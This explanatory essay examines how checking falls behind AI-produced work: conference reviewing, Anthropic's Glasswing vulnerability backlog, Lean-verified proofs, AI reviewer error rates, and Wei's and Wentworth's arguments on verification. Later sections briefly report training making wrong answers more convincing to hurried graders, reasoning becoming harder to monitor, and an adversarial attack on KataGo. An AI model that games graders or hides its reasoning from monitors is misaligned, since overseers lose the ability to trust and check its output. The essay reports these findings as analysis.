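The committee has 99 members, or about 17 papers each if one member reads each paper. If we assume for illustration that every paper gets three readers, each member has about 50 to read between the early November deadline and the decisions on February 1, or roughly four a week. Outside reviewers take on some of this work, but they come from the same small field. Submissions to other conferences have grown too. ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 60,000 papers for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

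STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers limited each author to five papers, made submissions public and required a video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

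The video tests whether the authors understand their result, not whether it is right. A wrong proof could pass if the speaker is fluent, while a correct one that nobody can explain could fail. The rule makes sense for a conference, where people come to hear talks and ask questions, but it does little to help reviewers find mistakes. Reviewers also don't have to watch the videos. Watching all of them once, at 25 minutes each, would take nearly 700 hours.

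Rejecting weak papers won't solve the problem if many of the extra papers are good. Uriel Feige, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, thinks works done almost entirely by AI increasingly match the quality of papers at the major conferences (Feige 2026, *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*). He also expects AI to make reviewing faster and better.

### Nearly 38,000 possible security flaws

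In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to look for security flaws in important software. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks what happened to the flaws its models found in open-source programs. These were the figures on November 2:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
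| Judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

People are the bottleneck at two stages. First, security experts have to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic says this stage limits how fast the process moves, and some confirmed flaws have still not been reported. Then the software's maintainers, often volunteers, have to understand the report, fix the flaw and release a new version.

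The first queue is growing quickly. On October 8, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, there were roughly 9,000 more possible flaws but only a few hundred more reviews. The numbers are rounded, and the company may not update all its counts at the same time.

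Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes than the dashboard's 629. In Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, he found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the dashboard's number includes flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to the report. Even by the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

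In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity reports that Anthropic's total of possible flaws rose by 11,813 between September 8 and November 2, while the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose by only 15. He takes this as a sign that the project has failed. But a flaw can be real and still unfixed, and repairs take time, so the low number reflects how much maintainers can handle more than how good the findings are. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells data about security flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them.

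Anthropic now also lets projects ask for reports that no person has reviewed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes this as an optional fast track for projects that already keep up with verified reports. The fast track shortens the queue at the security firms by moving the review work to the maintainers.

### When AI does the checking too

AI systems have sped up some checks as much as they have sped up the work. People took about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, whereas an AI system formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI systems also write fuzz tests, prove that programs can't crash and find faults in the kernels that check proofs.

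An automatic checker helps most when an AI system is usually wrong. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes an AI agent that tried 353 open Erdős problems and had to write its proofs in Lean. It solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The agent failed on more than 90% of the problems in each set, but Lean rejected the faulty proofs, so no mathematician had to read them. In DeepMind's earlier project, people had to find the good solutions themselves, and only 6.5% of the 200 were meaningfully correct.

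People still have to check that each formal statement has the right meaning, and this work grows with the number of theorems. The check takes little time for a theorem that needs 19 lines, but much longer when the definitions fill thousands of lines. For OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues estimated that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

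### What AI reviewers found in a 940-page proof

When there is no formal proof, AI systems can still look for mistakes in an argument. The best-known example is Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, which Ravi Vakil posted on November 20, 2026, a year earlier than planned. Torres records that within about eight hours, several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models". Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had already been reading the draft for months.

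The later translation into Lean confirmed that the proof had problems, as the AI-assisted readers had reported. But this doesn't show that AI models check proofs better than Conrad. He had not published a verdict, and he may already have found some of the same problems. Vakil also heard only from people who thought they had found something. Nobody counted how many reported problems were false alarms, or how many readers used a model that found no problems. One serious mistake is enough to make a proof fail, so a reviewer that misses most mistakes can still reject a bad proof. Accepting a good proof is harder, because the reviewer must not have missed anything.

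### How many errors do AI reviewers catch?

Researchers can judge a reviewer by the share of real errors it catches and the share of its reports that are false alarms. They can measure the first only on material whose errors they already know.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) tested AI models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, caught 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the 91, though some of the others may have been real mistakes that nobody had noticed. Models have improved a lot since then, as the Masullo case suggests.

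For software, the best catch rates on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known security flaws, rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. A model that misses 15% of known flaws may miss a larger share of unknown ones, and nobody has a list of those to check against.

Estimates of the false-alarm rate differ greatly. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, which puts the rate at 5.8%. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, published 34 of the reports he had received from Anthropic, and the rate among them was much higher. By then, his project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and not yet decided on the other nine. Depending on those decisions, between 56% and 82% of the 34 reports were false alarms.

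The results differ partly because the two groups counted different things. In Anthropic's figure, a finding counts as real if the bug exists, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. A maintainer can agree that a bug exists but decide that it isn't a security problem. The 94.2% also covers only the 17% of findings that the firms had reviewed.

Another likely reason is that programmers have already examined curl very thoroughly, so fewer flaws remain. Suppose a scanner catches 85% of real flaws and raises 20 false alarms in every program. In a program with 200 flaws, 170 of its 190 reports are right, but in one with 20 flaws, only 17 of 37 are. The second program's maintainer has far more reason to complain about the same scanner, because more than half of its reports are false.

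Judging how serious a flaw is can also be difficult. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In May, Stenberg's team spent hours on five findings that had been presented as confirmed and ended up with one low-severity vulnerability.

A good report can save the maintainer much of this work, for example by including an input that anyone can use to make the program crash. Cornelißen runs a small project that checks every AI finding and attaches a demonstration before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The project is tiny and chose its own targets, so comparing it with Glasswing isn't fair, but its results suggest that maintainers act on reports they can confirm quickly. The extra checking limits how many flaws such a project can report.

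### A reviewer with the same blind spots

An AI reviewer's catch rate can be misleading if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the system whose work it checks. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer caught 90% of errors in earlier tests, so people expect it to miss about 10, but it could miss more if the wrong proofs contain mistakes it also makes.

But suppose 40 of the wrong proofs rely on a false rule that the reviewer also applies, perhaps because both systems were trained on the same texts. The reviewer catches 90% of the other 60 and none of these 40, so it misses 46 wrong proofs (6 + 40).

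Adding a second copy of the same reviewer hardly helps. It would probably catch most of the six but miss the same 40, leaving about 41. A worse reviewer with different blind spots would be more useful. If it caught only 70% of errors, but every kind equally well, it would reduce the 46 to about 14.

In Meta's translation of mathematics textbooks, AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness, and Lean users later found obvious problems that the checkers had apparently missed. Masullo's draft was an easier test in this respect because he wrote it without AI, so no AI author had already overlooked its mistakes, and because the readers used several different models.

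Reviewers at STOC may use AI to check papers that the authors have already checked with AI. STOC offered authors an automated review before they submitted to its 2026 conference, and the organisers write in STOC's *Call for Papers* that they are exploring AI tools for both authors and reviewers in 2027. If the authors have already corrected everything a model flagged, a reviewer who runs the same model will probably find nothing new. The corrections improve the paper, but the second check adds little evidence that it is right.

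People can reduce the problem by using models from different companies, or by testing a reviewer on mistakes AI authors actually made instead of mistakes people planted. The strongest remedy is a check that works in a completely different way, such as Lean's kernel or a laboratory measurement.

People can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

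### Will AI master whatever people can check?

In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. During training, a computer can grade a model's many attempts at a task and make the successful approaches more likely. Where grading is fast and reliable, the model can learn from millions of attempts without a person looking at any of them.

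Go, formal proofs and the translation of Bun all fit this well. Protein structures fit too, even though measuring one can take months. Biologists had spent decades measuring structures before DeepMind trained AlphaFold, so a computer could compare each practice prediction with a known answer. Wei allows for this, because people can make a task easy to verify by preparing the answers in advance.

The cases also show a limit to his argument. Training makes a model better at passing the check, which may differ from what people want. KataGo learned to beat copies of itself but still loses to an attacker that traps its rings of stones. When people had a few minutes to grade a model's answers, training made the wrong answers more convincing without making the model better at the tasks. A reader's approval is also quick to measure, so by Wei's rule, models should become good at winning it.

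AI's success with proofs in ordinary language is harder to explain, because no simple program can grade them and experts needed about a day and a half for each one in First Proof's June round. Yet the best system solved nine of ten problems in October. Perhaps models carry over skills from tasks with better checks, or companies can train them well enough with AI graders. Either way, AI systems can become good at work that people still find slow to verify.

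### Is checking easier than producing?

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth questions the belief that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Many people draw this belief from computer science problems like factoring, where finding the answer is hard and checking it is easy. But those problems belong to a class called NP, which computer scientists define by how easily solutions can be checked, so they are weak evidence about other problems.

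Wentworth gives an example where checking is much harder than producing the work. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word. But deciding whether someone else's program will stop is the halting problem, which no method can solve for every program.

The checker doesn't have to accept every program. Whoever writes a program that stops can often explain why it stops, so the checker can require a proof and reject any program that lacks one. Claude's work with Theorem takes almost exactly this approach. Claude supplied a proof with each test program, so the kernel never had to determine on its own whether the program stops.

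Requiring a machine-checkable proof makes checking easy by giving the producer more work. For seL4, the program and its proof together took roughly eleven times as much work as the program alone. AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Alpöge's Riemann proof took about six weeks to produce, and one program checked it in under half an hour.

Other claims have no such proof. AlphaFold can't prove that a predicted protein structure is right, because somebody has to measure the molecule to find out. AlphaGo had no proof for move 37 either, and the best evidence came almost four years later from a stronger program. AI systems can write research proposals quickly, but researchers spent an average of 103 hours finding out whether each one worked. Wentworth's argument allows for cases like these, where checking an output was harder than producing it.

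Some claims about security flaws are easier to check than others. An input that crashes a program proves that a flaw exists, but no single input can prove that none remain. Even after a crash is confirmed, the maintainer still has to work out how serious the flaw is and how to repair it without breaking something else. Many of Anthropic's reports are now awaiting that work.

Wei and Wentworth can both be right, because Wei is describing tasks with good checks and Wentworth is warning against assuming that most tasks have them. The evidence supports Wentworth on that point, but it also shows that people can sometimes create a good check where none existed, by asking for a formal proof or collecting measurements in advance. Stronger AI systems should make formal proofs even easier to produce. They may also predict the effects of a ten-year water plan better than people can, but the council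 would still have to wait to find out whether the prediction was right.
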